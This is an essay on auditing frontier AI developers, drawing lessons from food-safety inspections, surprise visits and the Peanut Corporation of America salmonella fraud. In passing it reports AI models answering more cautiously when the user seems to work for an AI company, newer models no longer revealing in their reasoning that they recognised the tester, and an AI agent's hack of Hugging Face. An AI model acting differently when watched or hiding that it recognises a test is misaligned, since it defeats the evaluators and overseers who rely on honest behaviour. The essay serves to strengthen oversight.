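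A 2002 law created the accounting board that Brundage and colleagues take as the model for their "auditor of auditors". The board decides who may audit, investigates bad audits and fines the firms responsible, which gives it powers that no food accreditation body has. But under the law, listed companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Copying the board would give AI a strong overseer, but auditors would keep the same basic incentive because the companies they audit would still pay them.

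Any such body would also need standards to measure auditors against. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluation needs measurement standards and a clear division of responsibilities to avoid becoming "a checkbox exercise". Without agreed measurements, an overseer of AI auditors would end up like many food accreditation bodies, reading files to check whether the auditor followed its own procedures.

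With only six companies under the accord, the first version of this body might need a staff of perhaps a dozen. They could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign them, hold the fees, pick audits at random for back-checks, and publish how often the second team disagreed with the first. The developers should not appoint the body's directors, and its income should not depend on how many auditors it approves. It would also need the power to remove an auditor from the list. In such a small field, removal might leave a developer with no auditor for months, so the body would have to be willing to let an audit run late instead of accepting a bad one.

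## Deciding when to audit and how long to stay

An auditor who is independent and fairly paid can still get tired, and a plant can still clean up the day before a visit. The best evidence on both problems comes from government health inspectors, who often check more than one kitchen a day and record when each visit starts.

### Tired inspectors cite fewer violations

*Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) analysed 12,017 inspections by 86 health inspectors in Alaska, Camden County in New Jersey and Lake County in Illinois. The inspectors visited 3,399 restaurants, grocers, schools and other places that handle food, and cited an average of 2.4 violations per visit. The records included start and end times, so the researchers could reconstruct each inspector's day.

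Inspectors might find less in the afternoon because kitchens are cleaner then, or because they leave the cleaner places until last. To account for this, Ibanez and Toffel mainly compared the same inspector's visits to the same place on different days. If an inspector cites three violations at a school canteen when it is the first visit of the day and two when it is the third, a permanently clean kitchen or a permanently lenient inspector can't explain the difference. The researchers also adjusted for the time of day, the date, the type of inspection and the number of earlier inspections. If anything, inspectors visited places with worse records very slightly later in the day, which would hide the effect of tiredness.

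Citations fell by 3.15% for each inspection an inspector had already done that day. The reductions compound, so the fourth inspection of a day yields about 9% fewer citations than the first (1 − 0.9685³). The final article, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), measures tiredness in hours instead of visits and finds 3.73% fewer citations for each hour already spent inspecting. An average inspection lasted 63 minutes, so by that measure three earlier ones would reduce citations by about 11%. Either way, inspectors miss roughly one violation for every four of these late visits. Fewer than a tenth of the inspections were an inspector's fourth or later of the day.

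Inspectors also cited about 5% fewer violations when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time. They seem to have hurried, because these visits were 4.3% shorter while the number of citations per hour stayed much the same. The drop was mostly in citations for minor violations, and Ibanez and Toffel found no clear effect on the critical ones that lead most directly to illness. Tiredness over the course of the day did seem to reduce critical citations, by about 3% an hour, though that estimate is less certain.

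Inspectors also cited about 1.5% more violations at a site for each violation they had cited at the previous one. If the previous site had clearly got worse since its last inspection, they cited about 8% more violations at the next, but a clear improvement made no difference. Ibanez and Toffel suggest that a bad kitchen makes inspectors less trusting of kitchens in general. They treat the extra citations as real violations that inspectors would otherwise have missed, because inspectors need evidence for each citation.

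These effects are small compared with the 29-point gap that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat when plants paid their own auditors. A better timetable won't fix an audit distorted by a bad incentive, but it costs almost nothing. A private auditor usually spends a day or more at one plant, so the lesson is probably about the order of work within the visit. It makes sense to inspect the wet, hard-to-clean areas in the morning and check the pest-control paperwork after lunch, although the study did not test this.

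### The claim of 19 million avoidable illnesses

Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* reported that Americans could avoid 19 million foodborne illnesses a year. That would be a huge achievement in a country with about 48 million such illnesses. The figure came from an earlier version of the research, and the supplement to the final article raises it to 21 million. Both are extrapolations, and the later one has four steps:

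1. If tiredness and overtime had no effect, and the extra alertness after a bad site doubled, inspectors would find 11% more violations, according to *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*.
2. An older study of Los Angeles restaurants linked a 5% improvement in hygiene scores to a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. At that ratio, 11% more violations found and fixed means 44% fewer admissions.
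3. The United States has about 128,000 such admissions a year, and 44% of them is about 56,000.
4. There are about 373 illnesses for every admission, which gives 21 million.

The first step requires much more than rescheduling inspections. In the 2017 working paper, removing the effect of earlier inspections would by itself have increased citations by only 3.1%, and nobody knows how to keep inspectors as alert as they are after inspecting a filthy kitchen. The third step counts all foodborne illness, including illness from food cooked at home, which restaurant inspectors cannot prevent.

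The second step is the weakest. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the 20% fall did not hold up with better data and methods. They point to a record salmonella outbreak in Southern California, which put many people in hospital before Los Angeles began grading restaurants and made the later fall look like a result of grading. Jin and Leslie (2019), who did the original study, defended it in a reply under the same title, but accepted that the fall in Los Angeles was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. We would expect this if the outbreak explained the fall.

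Ibanez and Toffel say their estimates are illustrative and uncertain. Their evidence that tired inspectors miss violations is good, but we can't use it to work out how many people fall ill as a result.

### Kitchens that expected the inspector

In Los Angeles County, several food businesses often share a hotel or food court, and inspectors sometimes visit more than one of them on the same day. Once the first has seen the inspector, the others can prepare. *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) compared inspections of the same business and found that inspectors detected 7.75% more violations when it was the only one inspected at its site that day. This probably understates the effect of surprise, because the data did not show which business was inspected first on shared days, so some businesses that had no warning were counted with those that did.

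*Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) used 8,375 Las Vegas inspections with recorded starting times, covering 1,312 restaurants in casinos, hotels and shopping malls. Inspectors often visited several restaurants in one trip. When they inspected a restaurant first, they gave it 21% more penalty points and cited 31% more critical violations than when they inspected it later. Restaurants inspected later had an average of 84 minutes' warning.

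Tired inspectors could produce the same pattern, since the later restaurants also come later in the inspector's day. Makofske therefore repeated the analysis using only those later inspections that began within an hour of the start of the inspector's shift, and the result barely changed. Neighbours warning one another may also explain some of the apparent tiredness in Ibanez and Toffel's study, because their inspectors grouped visits by location to save travel.

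The restaurants with warning mostly fixed what they could fix quickly. Inspectors found 26% more lapses such as unwashed hands and reused disposable items in restaurants they visited first than in those with warning. The difference was only about 5% for faults in plumbing, refrigeration or pest control, which nobody can repair in an hour or two.

Maricopa County, Arizona, gave longer notice. In May 2020, because of the pandemic, it began inspecting the kitchens of hospitals, nursing homes and similar places by video call, on a date agreed in advance. Most other food businesses still had surprise visits. An inspector on a video call can't see everything, so a fall in violations might only mean that the inspector missed them. Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, avoided this problem by looking at five violations that show up in a simple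 test, such as holding a thermometer in the food or dipping a paper strip in the cleaning solution. Staff had to do these tests on camera, so the inspector could still see a failure.

The video inspections found 53% fewer of those five violations, and the drop disappeared when surprise visits resumed. On the first surprise visit afterwards, inspectors found 25% more violations of all kinds than before the pandemic. The kitchens had apparently cleaned up for the calls and become less careful between them. The pandemic put unusual strain on nursing homes and hospitals, which could explain part of the increase, although Makofske compared them with other places that had the same types of permit. He also cites Zou's study of American air-pollution monitors that run only every sixth day. Satellite data showed slightly cleaner air on those days.

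Advance notice helps a plant hide bad habits much more than bad buildings. A plant that knows the audit date, as the peanut plant in Georgia did, can sweep its floors and remind staff to wash their hands. Jensen Farms could not have rebuilt its trench drain with a week's warning, so a surprise audit would have added little there unless the auditor had recognised that the drain was bad.

### Surprise audits in food schemes

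The main GFSI-recognised schemes, including BRCGS and SQF, now require at least one unannounced audit every three years. BRCGS adds a plus sign to grades earned in unannounced audits so buyers can identify them. A plant can also choose to have all its audits unannounced.

SQF holds one surprise audit every three years, within a 60-day window around the plant's usual audit date. This is better than no surprise audits, but a manager who cleaned properly only when an auditor might appear would have to do so on just 60 days out of 1,095, or about 5% of the time, plus a few days for the announced audits. A window covering the whole year would be much harder to game, even with the same number of audits.

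Unannounced visits waste some time. The person with the keys to the records may be on holiday, or the production line may not be running. Early in the pandemic, Maricopa's inspectors kept arriving unannounced and found many businesses closed. A sensible compromise is to announce the part of the audit that needs particular managers and documents, and to inspect the production floor unannounced on a different day.

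### Short tests on a date the developer chooses

Most outside tests of AI models are announced inspections. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, evaluators often got the final version of a model shortly before its release. METR had about three weeks with o3 before OpenAI released it in April 2025. The developer decides when the model is ready, so it knows when the test will happen and roughly how long the evaluator will have.

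A test at that point comes too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research argues that it could not have caught an OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in making this argument, since it wants to work inside developers and OpenAI chose it as an assessor in November. But the incidents at Anthropic described earlier also happened in test environments, before any customer was involved. An evaluator who finds a serious fault a few days before a launch is also asking the company to delay a product it may already have promised to customers.

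An audit's conclusions can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that they may become misleading within days or weeks as the developer keeps changing the model. A food plant changes too, but it rarely replaces its main production line between visits without the auditor noticing at the next one.

More access doesn't help much if auditors don't have time to use it. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. At two minutes each, a million documents would take one person about 17 years of full-time work. In its 27.5 person-weeks at Anthropic, METR's team could have read about 3% of them if it had done nothing else.

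### Do AI reviewers tire in the same way?

Nobody appears to have tested whether these scheduling effects occur among people who review AI evidence, such as transcripts of a model's behaviour. Tiredness seems the most likely to affect them, because reading transcripts for hours takes steady attention. But Ibanez and Toffel think health inspectors also tire from moving around kitchens and arguing with owners, and a transcript reviewer does neither. A reviewer can also stop halfway through a file and finish it the next morning without the return trip an inspector would have to make.

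An AI evaluator with two days left before a release date has much the same reason to hurry as an inspector who wants to avoid overtime. Kitchen inspectors who hurried seem to have left out mostly minor citations. We can't assume the same of AI evaluators, because the slowest and most difficult tests may be the ones that reveal the worst dangers, and an evaluator who runs out of time will probably drop those first.

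The effect of one result on the next is harder to predict. A reviewer who has just read an alarming transcript might become stricter, as the health inspectors did, or might find the next transcript mild by comparison. Ibanez and Toffel cite a study in which judges, loan reviewers and baseball umpires, unlike the inspectors, were more likely to decide in someone's favour straight after a refusal.

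Evaluation organisations could easily test whether reviewers become more lenient as the day goes on. They could give the same 200 transcripts to several reviewers in different random orders, with copies of a few transcripts placed both early and late in the day. If reviewers mark the late copies more leniently, they need shorter shifts. Health departments can't run this test because a kitchen is never in the same state twice. Until someone runs the experiment, it would be prudent to shuffle the order, read the most serious cases first and have a second person check a sample of the transcripts reviewed at the end of the day.

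### Alternatives to one scheduled test

Four methods could make an AI audit harder to prepare for, or stop it from going out of date.

| Method | Does the developer know when it happens? | What it can examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests through ordinary accounts | Not if it can't recognise the tester | Released models, as customers get them | Misses internal models and company practices |
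| Retests after changes | Yes | The new version or safeguard | The developer may decide what counts as a change |
| Continuous monitoring | Yes, because it never stops | Whatever the monitors record | Somebody has to read the alerts |
| Embedded evaluators | Partly, because they are already inside | Internal models, records and staff | Evaluators may grow too close to their hosts |

**Tests through ordinary accounts** come closest to a surprise restaurant inspection. The tester signs up like any customer, needs no permission to start, and can repeat the tests whenever a new model goes on sale.

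An audit is a surprise only if the tester's account looks ordinary. A company could recognise a well-known tester by its name, its payment details or thousands of similar requests, so testers should spread their work over several accounts where the terms of service allow it. The model can also respond differently depending on who the tester appears to be. Krywko reports that in August 2026, researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing the user's apparent identity. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Some older models wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

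Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when nothing suggests a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both points seem right. An audit needs samples of ordinary use to show how a model behaves today, and designed tests to show how it might behave in situations that haven't come up yet.

**Retests after changes** deal with the problem that the tested model may not be the one on sale. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the assumptions behind them and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. They would also have new releases and serious incidents trigger a review. Under a rule like this, Jensen Farms would have had a review when it replaced its washing line. An AI audit contract could require a retest when the developer:

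- trains the model further or releases a new version;
- removes or weakens a safeguard that the auditor relied on;
- gives the model new tools, or access to more of the company's own systems;
- finds that the model has caused or nearly caused serious harm;
- has gone six months without a full test, whatever else has happened.

Developers may update a model every week, and nobody can run a full audit 52 times a year. A short automatic test after each update could show whether a longer test is needed. If the short test raised a false alarm 5% of the time, weekly updates would lead to two or three unnecessary longer tests a year, which is tolerable. The short test should compare each update with the last version that had a full audit, not with last week's version. Otherwise, the share of harmful requests the model refuses could fall by half a percentage point in each of ten updates, and nobody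 would notice the total drop of five points.

**Continuous monitoring** replaces the single visit with a permanent record. In a cold store, an auditor might measure the temperature at eleven in the morning, while an automatic logger also records the night when the cooling failed. Brundage and colleagues would use automated monitoring for what changes fast, such as a model's answers to outside users and the settings of the software around it. They would keep occasional deep reviews for what changes slowly, such as a company's governance and how seriously its staff take safety.

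Monitoring removes any advantage from cleaning up before a visit, but it only covers what somebody thought to measure. Alerts also take time to check. If a system raises 200 a day and each takes five minutes, two people will do little else, and the later alerts may get less attention. The auditor should also keep its own copy of the records, because a temperature log proves little if the plant manager can edit it.

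### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies to verify that the companies were slowing their work on more capable models. The evaluators at Anthropic would get access similar to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends starting with how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models behave as intended. GovAI wants the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators already inside the company could look at a model months before its release. They could also make small surprise checks with almost no extra effort,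 because they wouldn't have to travel or ask for a pass.

Those checks would be most useful for things a company could tidy up quickly. With a week's notice, managers can clear a backlog of unread safety alerts, withdraw permissions that an agent should never have had, or remind staff of a procedure nobody follows. They can't redesign the company's security in that time. An embedded evaluator should therefore ask to see current alerts without notice, but can safely schedule a discussion of security design a month ahead.

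A company can also offer much less than the word "embedded" suggests. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-like access. OpenAI described the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which calls for less than Altman pledged. Apollo similarly warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that these evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove specific safety claims by the developer, which would at least make it obvious when they had too little access to reach an answer.

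The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum sets minimum conditions, including the rules on ownership and payment described earlier. It also calls for each company to host several evaluation organisations with expertise in different risks, which should be free to report disagreements with one another or with the company's staff. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and the terms they accepted. Hosting several organisations takes a lot of staff for such a small field. Two organisations with two people each at six companies would need 24 people, more than the 18 full-time experts that the levy described earlier would pay for.

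### Nuclear inspectors and the risk of capture

Bak-Coleman points out that the idea comes from nuclear safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed resident inspectors, who are government employees, at the country's nuclear power plants, normally at least two at each site. Federal rules require a plant to give them office space and the same access as its regular employees, and forbid staff to tell others that an inspector has arrived. An inspector can therefore work at the same plant for years and still walk into the control room unexpectedly.

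Embedded AI evaluators work inside the company but have no legal right to be there, so they stay only as long as the company wants them. Anthropic would also keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from their reports, though Amodei says it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. An AI company that wanted to copy more of the nuclear model could easily promise not to warn its teams when evaluators are about to look at their work.

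Long stays also create a risk of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk who go to Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Because of this risk, the nuclear regulator has normally limited inspectors to seven years at one site. Daily inspection does not guarantee safety either, as an outbreak at a Boar's Head meat plant showed in 2024.

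In Ibanez and Toffel's study of health inspections, inspectors who returned to a place they had inspected before cited about 11% fewer violations, even though they stayed more than 8% longer. Familiarity may explain some of the drop, but the places may also have improved in ways the researchers couldn't fully adjust for. Either way, the extra time didn't produce extra findings. A longer stay is worthwhile only if the evaluator keeps looking for new things.

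A sensible plan is to have an embedded team stay for six months or a year, and have a colleague who never visits the company challenge its draft reports. Once a year, a second organisation should spend a week or two re-examining questions the team has already answered. If the team reports fewer problems over time and the second organisation agrees, the company has probably improved. If the second organisation instead finds a dozen problems in its first week, the embedded team should be replaced.

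## Getting evidence the audited firm could withhold

A surprise visit can show an auditor how a plant looks on an ordinary day, but not what its managers know about the food. In 2008 the Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) had laboratory reports of salmonella in products from its plant in Blakely, Georgia. Two auditing firms examined the plant that spring and gave it high marks without seeing a positive salmonella test.

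### What the company knew

PCA sold peanut butter, peanut paste and chopped nuts to other food companies. Peanut processors normally have a laboratory test a sample from each batch, or lot, before shipping it. Many of PCA's customers wanted a certificate with every lot showing that the test had found no bacteria. At a House hearing, investigators said that PCA's products had tested positive for salmonella 12 times since June 2007 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The Salmonella Outbreak*, 2009). The private laboratories had reported those results only to PCA, their client.

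*USA v. Michael Parnell, et al* (2018), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, describes how PCA handled such results. At the direction of its president, Stewart Parnell, the company retested contaminated lots until a test came back negative. It shipped some lots before the results arrived and others after a confirmed positive. In June 2008 Mary Wilkerson, the plant's quality assurance director, wrote in an email that one production line had a salmonella problem "at least every other week if not every week". That would mean far more than 12 positives, though she may have been exaggerating or counting preliminary results.

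PCA deceived the snack and cereal maker Kellogg more systematically. From September 2007, it labelled samples of peanut paste with the numbers of lots it had not yet shipped, so that when a later lot went to Kellogg, its certificate showed the test result from an earlier lot. Between January 2008 and January 2009, more than 60% of the paste lots for Kellogg were never tested for bacteria.

### Two high scores in two months

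AIB International, originally the American Institute of Baking, audited the Blakely plant in March 2008 and scored it 910 out of 1,000, a "superior" rating. In April another firm, NSF Cook & Thurber, gave it 91 out of 100. NSF told Supermarket News that it had found 21 areas of noncompliance and that the score was in the bottom quarter of its audits that year.

The two auditors missed the positive tests for different reasons. AIB's auditor, Eugene Hatfield, checked that the plant had a testing programme but did not ask for the results. NSF asked for the results, but PCA showed it no positives.

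Hatfield also had less than a day to inspect a plant that processed several million pounds of peanuts a month. According to a New York Times investigation reproduced in Marler Clark's *Food Safety Problems Slip Past Private Inspectors* (2009), he asked for more time, but PCA would pay for it only in future audits. He did not know that peanuts readily carry salmonella, although the year before, investigators had traced an outbreak to a peanut butter plant 70 miles away. AIB's chief executive, James Munyon, said Hatfield was well qualified and had extensive experience in the peanut industry.

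A famous email used as evidence against Hatfield is weaker than it looks, because it was sent after the audit in question. In *Stupak statement on industry's role in protecting the nation's food supply*, Congressman Bart Stupak quoted the auditor telling the plant manager, "You lucky guy. I am your AIB auditor." Stupak said the audit that followed ended in a "superior" rating, but he dated the email to 22 December 2008, nine months after AIB had given that rating. Munyon's account in Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009) fits the dates better. He said Hatfield was arranging an audit for early 2009, which never took place because PCA went out of business. PCA did know in advance about the March 2008 visit, but not from this email.

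### The outbreak and the prison sentences

CDC's *2008-2009 Salmonella Outbreak Linked to Peanut Butter* (2009) counted 714 people infected in 46 states, half of them aged 16 or younger. It reported that infection "may have contributed to" nine deaths. Most people with salmonella never get tested, so the true number of illnesses was probably above 20,000.

FDA inspectors entered the plant in January 2009 and found salmonella in two places, one of them three feet from finished peanut butter. They got PCA's test records only by invoking a bioterrorism law. An investigator who already knew of four positive tests asked Parnell about others in 2008, and he said he knew of none.

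A jury convicted Parnell, his brother Michael and Wilkerson in 2014. In 2015 a judge sentenced Stewart Parnell to 28 years, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company Officials Sentenced to Prison* calls the largest criminal sentence ever in a food safety case. Michael Parnell, who managed the sales to Kellogg, got 20 years, and Wilkerson got five for obstructing justice. Two former plant managers, Daniel Kilgore and Samuel Lightsey, pleaded guilty and testified against the others. Kilgore got six years and Lightsey got three. An appeals court rejected the brothers' latest challenge in August 2025, and Food Safety News' *Six years of appeals ends* (2025) lists release dates of 2038 for Stewart and 2031 for Michael.

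### What Nestlé's own auditors found

Nestlé USA had sent its own employees to inspect PCA's plants. At Blakely in 2002, they found rodent droppings, live beetles and no plan for dealing with hazards such as salmonella. In 2006 they visited PCA's plant in Plainview, Texas. *Private inspections of food companies seen as weak* (Alonso-Zaldivar, 2009) reports that they found at least 50 mouse carcasses in and around the building, and again no plan to monitor for dangerous bacteria. Nestlé USA rejected PCA as a supplier. Two years later AIB, which PCA paid, rated the Texas plant "superior".

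Nestlé's audits were not especially long or expensive. According to Food Engineering's *Congressional hearings put food processors in the hot seat* (2009), each took a full day and cost about $1,800, compared with about $1,000 for AIB's standard audit. Kellogg, which relied on AIB's audits, lost at least $65 million on its recalls, enough to pay for about 36,000 audits at Nestlé's price.

Nestlé's auditors also managed without the hidden test results, because they looked for a plan to control bacteria and found that there wasn't one. Inventing years of records for a programme that never existed is much harder than removing a bad result from a folder. Other buyers had a similar warning, which nobody had concealed. According to CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009), Congressman Henry Waxman told company executives that an earlier third-party audit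 had shown no "critical control points" at the Georgia plant, meaning no steps designed to stop a hazard such as salmonella.

The comparison probably makes buyers' audits look better than they are. Congress published Nestlé's reports because they contrasted sharply with AIB's, and nobody has counted the buyers' audits that missed problems. Nestlé's visits also took place two and six years before AIB's. Two Nestlé affiliates still had to recall products in 2009, perhaps because Nestlé's rejection of PCA did not apply to the whole group or because PCA's peanuts reached them through another supplier.

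### The defence that audits can't find fraud

AIB's head of marketing, Brian Soddy, told Supermarket News that Hatfield "did nothing wrong". He said the audit had involved checking documents, programmes, equipment and the building at a single point in time. Munyon pointed out that NSF had given nearly the same score and that Georgia's state inspectors had reported only minor violations. He added that both audits had raised concerns about mould, maintenance, possible cross-contamination and a lack of leadership in quality assurance.

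An article in Quality Assurance Magazine argues that third-party auditors can't discover dishonesty among a supplier's senior managers, and that nobody designed audits for that purpose. An auditor has no legal power to demand a document and depends on the honesty of the people being audited. Audits began about 50 years earlier as a way to help plants improve, and customers only later started using them to choose suppliers and defend themselves in court.

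This is a fair account of what AIB had agreed to do. It is also hard to blame only one careless man when a second firm and the state's inspectors missed the same thing. But PCA's customers thought they were buying more than AIB had agreed to provide. Brundage and colleagues describe the same "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes that an audit rules out fraud and auditors see their task as more modest.

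Workers at the PCA plant cited the audits when reporters from The New York Times asked why they had not pursued their own concerns. An audit that can't detect concealment may therefore make things worse by reassuring the people who could have exposed it.

An auditor also doesn't need legal powers to ask for a year of test results, or to report that the firm refused. Hatfield should have asked, but NSF's experience suggests that asking would not have been enough, because PCA would have shown him only the negative results.

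### Why a concealing plant looks like a safe one

Jensen Farms and PCA both passed audits they should have failed, but for different reasons. The Jensen brothers believed their shed was safe and let the auditor see that the wash water had no disinfectant. A better auditor with better rules could have caught that error. PCA committed fraud, so the auditors' evidence was misleading. A plant that withholds its bad results shows an auditor only clean ones, just as a safe plant does, so spending another day on the same records won't help the auditor tell them apart.

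Retesting shows how easily a dangerous lot can acquire a clean record. Stephen Sundlof, then the FDA's head of food safety, told Congress that repeated tests of a contaminated product can all miss the salmonella. Suppose that a test finds the bacteria in a contaminated lot with probability *d*, and that a firm will test the lot up to *k* times, stopping at the first negative. The chance that the lot ends up with a clean certificate is

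1 − *d*^*k*

If *d* is 50% (an invented figure), a contaminated lot has a 50% chance of getting a clean certificate with one test and a 94% chance with up to four. A negative retest therefore doesn't cancel a confirmed positive. An auditor who sees only the final certificate can't know whether it came from the first test or the fourth.

An AI developer could do the same without lying. Its staff might run a safety test four times with slightly different settings, decide that the three worrying runs were faulty, and give the auditor only the fourth. They may be right about the three runs, but the auditor should judge that.

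### Samples and laboratory results

Auditors could take their own samples, but Jill Hollingsworth, who ran the SQF food scheme, objected that one or two samples on a given day are "very unreliable". For example, if 5% of lots are contaminated and a test finds the bacteria half the time, a single sample has a 2.5% chance of detecting the contamination. Three samples from different lots have about a 7% chance, and twenty have about a 40% chance. Georgia's inspectors took three samples from PCA's plant in August 2007, two months after the company's first known positive test, and found nothing.

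Swabbing the building works better than sampling the product, because bacteria can live in a crack or a drain for months while batches of product are made and shipped. Sundlof conceded that swabs of the plant would have led the FDA to the problem earlier.

AI evaluators already take their own samples whenever they test a model, and they can take far more than any food auditor could afford. They can send a model the same request a thousand times in an afternoon. But they need to confirm that the developer has given them the model it actually uses, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the files.

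A second remedy is for laboratories to send results straight to the auditor or regulator. Two laboratory executives told Congress that this would be simple, since their systems could email a report to anyone. Direct reporting would have exposed PCA's positive test results in 2007, but not the false lot numbers, because the laboratories could not check the labels on the samples.

Direct reporting to the FDA could also lead firms to test less, since testing was voluntary. Sundlof shared this worry. The answer is to require a minimum number of tests, so that firms can't avoid bad results by testing less.

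A similar rule requires financial auditors to ask a client's bank, not the client, how much money is in the account. At Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, auditors had instead relied for years on documents from the company and a trustee as evidence of €1.9 billion that probably never existed.

Most AI developers hire outside specialists to attack their models before release. These specialists could send their reports to the auditor and the developer at the same time. The developer should also give the auditor a list of every outside tester it has used in the past year, including any it has dropped. PCA moved its samples to a different laboratory after one reported high bacterial counts, and an auditor with such a list would have seen the switch.

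Developers run most of their safety tests themselves, so evaluators often have no outside laboratory to ask for results. The nearest substitute is a log that records every test automatically and can't be edited by the testing staff. Here too, staff may avoid running a test if they fear the result, so the audit contract should name the tests they must run.

### Raw records and the people who know them

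NSF asked for test results and got an incomplete set, so an auditor needs a way to check that nothing is missing. The usual method is to compare records that different people keep for different purposes. PCA put future lot numbers on its samples, so an auditor who compared the laboratory's delivery dates with the plant's production dates would probably have found lots that the laboratory tested before the plant made them.

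The same comparison works for AI. A safety result older than the model's last round of training describes a different model. An auditor could also compare the list of safety tests with the records of computing use, and ask about any large job that appears in only one of them. This takes time and technical skill. A determined fraudster can forge both records, but making them agree is much harder than leaving a page out of one.

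Auditors can learn things from interviews that nobody wrote down. A former manager of the Blakely plant told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that workers thoroughly sanitised it only before the annual audits for Kellogg. An auditor might have heard this in 2008 by talking to workers without their managers in the room. Hatfield's audit noted that the plant's technical manager had left and that the head of cleaning had taken over. Calling the former technical manager would have been an obvious and easy next step.

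AI auditors should likewise choose whom to interview, instead of accepting a list from the company, and should include people who recently resigned from safety teams. Former employees may have signed agreements that discourage them from talking. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away departing staff's shares if they criticised the company. A developer should therefore release current and former staff from confidentiality for the audit.

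Some people will try to warn outsiders without waiting for an interview. Kenneth Kendrick, a manager at PCA's Texas plant in 2006, says he told Parnell about rodents and a leaking roof that let in bird faeces. In ABC News' *Former Manager Says Peanut Plant Complaints Ignored* (2009), he says he also emailed the Texas health department and got no reply, but state officials say they found no record of any email from him. According to Food Safety News' *Praise for an Unlikely Whistleblower*, he also wrote anonymously to PCA's customers, and the only answer he got was from a non-profit, STOP Foodborne Illness. It got him a meeting with the FDA in January 2009, when people were already ill.

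Kendrick's main difficulty was that nobody answered his letters. A 2011 US law protects food workers from retaliation for reporting violations, but protection alone would not have gotten him a response. Whistleblowers also need someone whose job is to read and investigate their reports. Auditors are well placed to do this because the audit gives them a reason to be in the plant, and they can use a tip to decide where to look.

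California's SB 53 protects AI developers' employees who work on catastrophic risks and report a serious danger. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but does not mention outside auditors. An audit contract should fill this gap by giving all staff and contractors a confidential way to reach the auditor and forbidding the company to punish anyone who uses it. Some tips will be mistaken or malicious, so the auditor should treat any tip as a reason to investigate, not as a finding.

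### What different levels of access can reveal

A developer can give auditors access to four quite different kinds of evidence, though people who discuss AI audits often talk about "access" as if it were one thing.

| Access to | What the evaluator sees | What it can reveal | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The model's answers to the evaluator's requests | Whether the model can or will do something dangerous in a test | Why it answered as it did, and how it behaves in situations nobody tested |
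| Reasoning | The text many models write while working towards an answer | Plans, doubts and shortcuts that the final answer leaves out | Anything that influences the model but does not appear in the text |
| Internals | The numbers that make up the model, and its calculations as it runs | Signs of knowledge or intentions that the model's text leaves out | Much of their meaning, since researchers can interpret only part of them |
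| Training records | The data, the behaviour the developer rewarded, and earlier test results | How a problem arose, when staff noticed it and what they did about it | Whatever the developer never recorded or has deleted |

The information PCA hid was in its records. An auditor who mainly fears that a developer is hiding something should likewise ask for the training and testing records first, even though access to the model's internals is the most technically impressive kind. Internals matter more if the auditor fears that the model has a problem nobody at the company has noticed.

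Most evaluators see only a model's outputs, as ordinary users do. Brundage and colleagues found that, by December 2025, a small but growing number of projects with government institutes had tried deeper access, such as to models' reasoning and internal documents, but access to model internals remained "highly limited". Private evaluators sometimes got more than outputs too. For example, OpenAI let METR read GPT-5's reasoning before releasing the model in August 2025.

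A few evaluators got deeper access in 2026. METR could not have done its study of Anthropic by testing a released model, and OpenAI's November agreements also promise more than ordinary access. It is hard to say how typical these arrangements are, because developers' reports often omit the methods of outside tests and sometimes don't name the evaluator.

Even the best of this access does not rule out a case like PCA. Of the four assurance levels described earlier, only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, and that level is not yet feasible. AI auditors should therefore write that a developer "showed us no evidence of" a danger rather than that it "has no evidence of" one.

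### Security and trade secrets

Food companies have few good reasons to hide a salmonella result, which is embarrassing but doesn't reveal how to make their product. AI developers have good reasons to limit access. Anyone who copies a model's weights has stolen the product. Competitors can learn from training records how to build a similar model, and a detailed account of how testers got past a safeguard could help criminals do the same.

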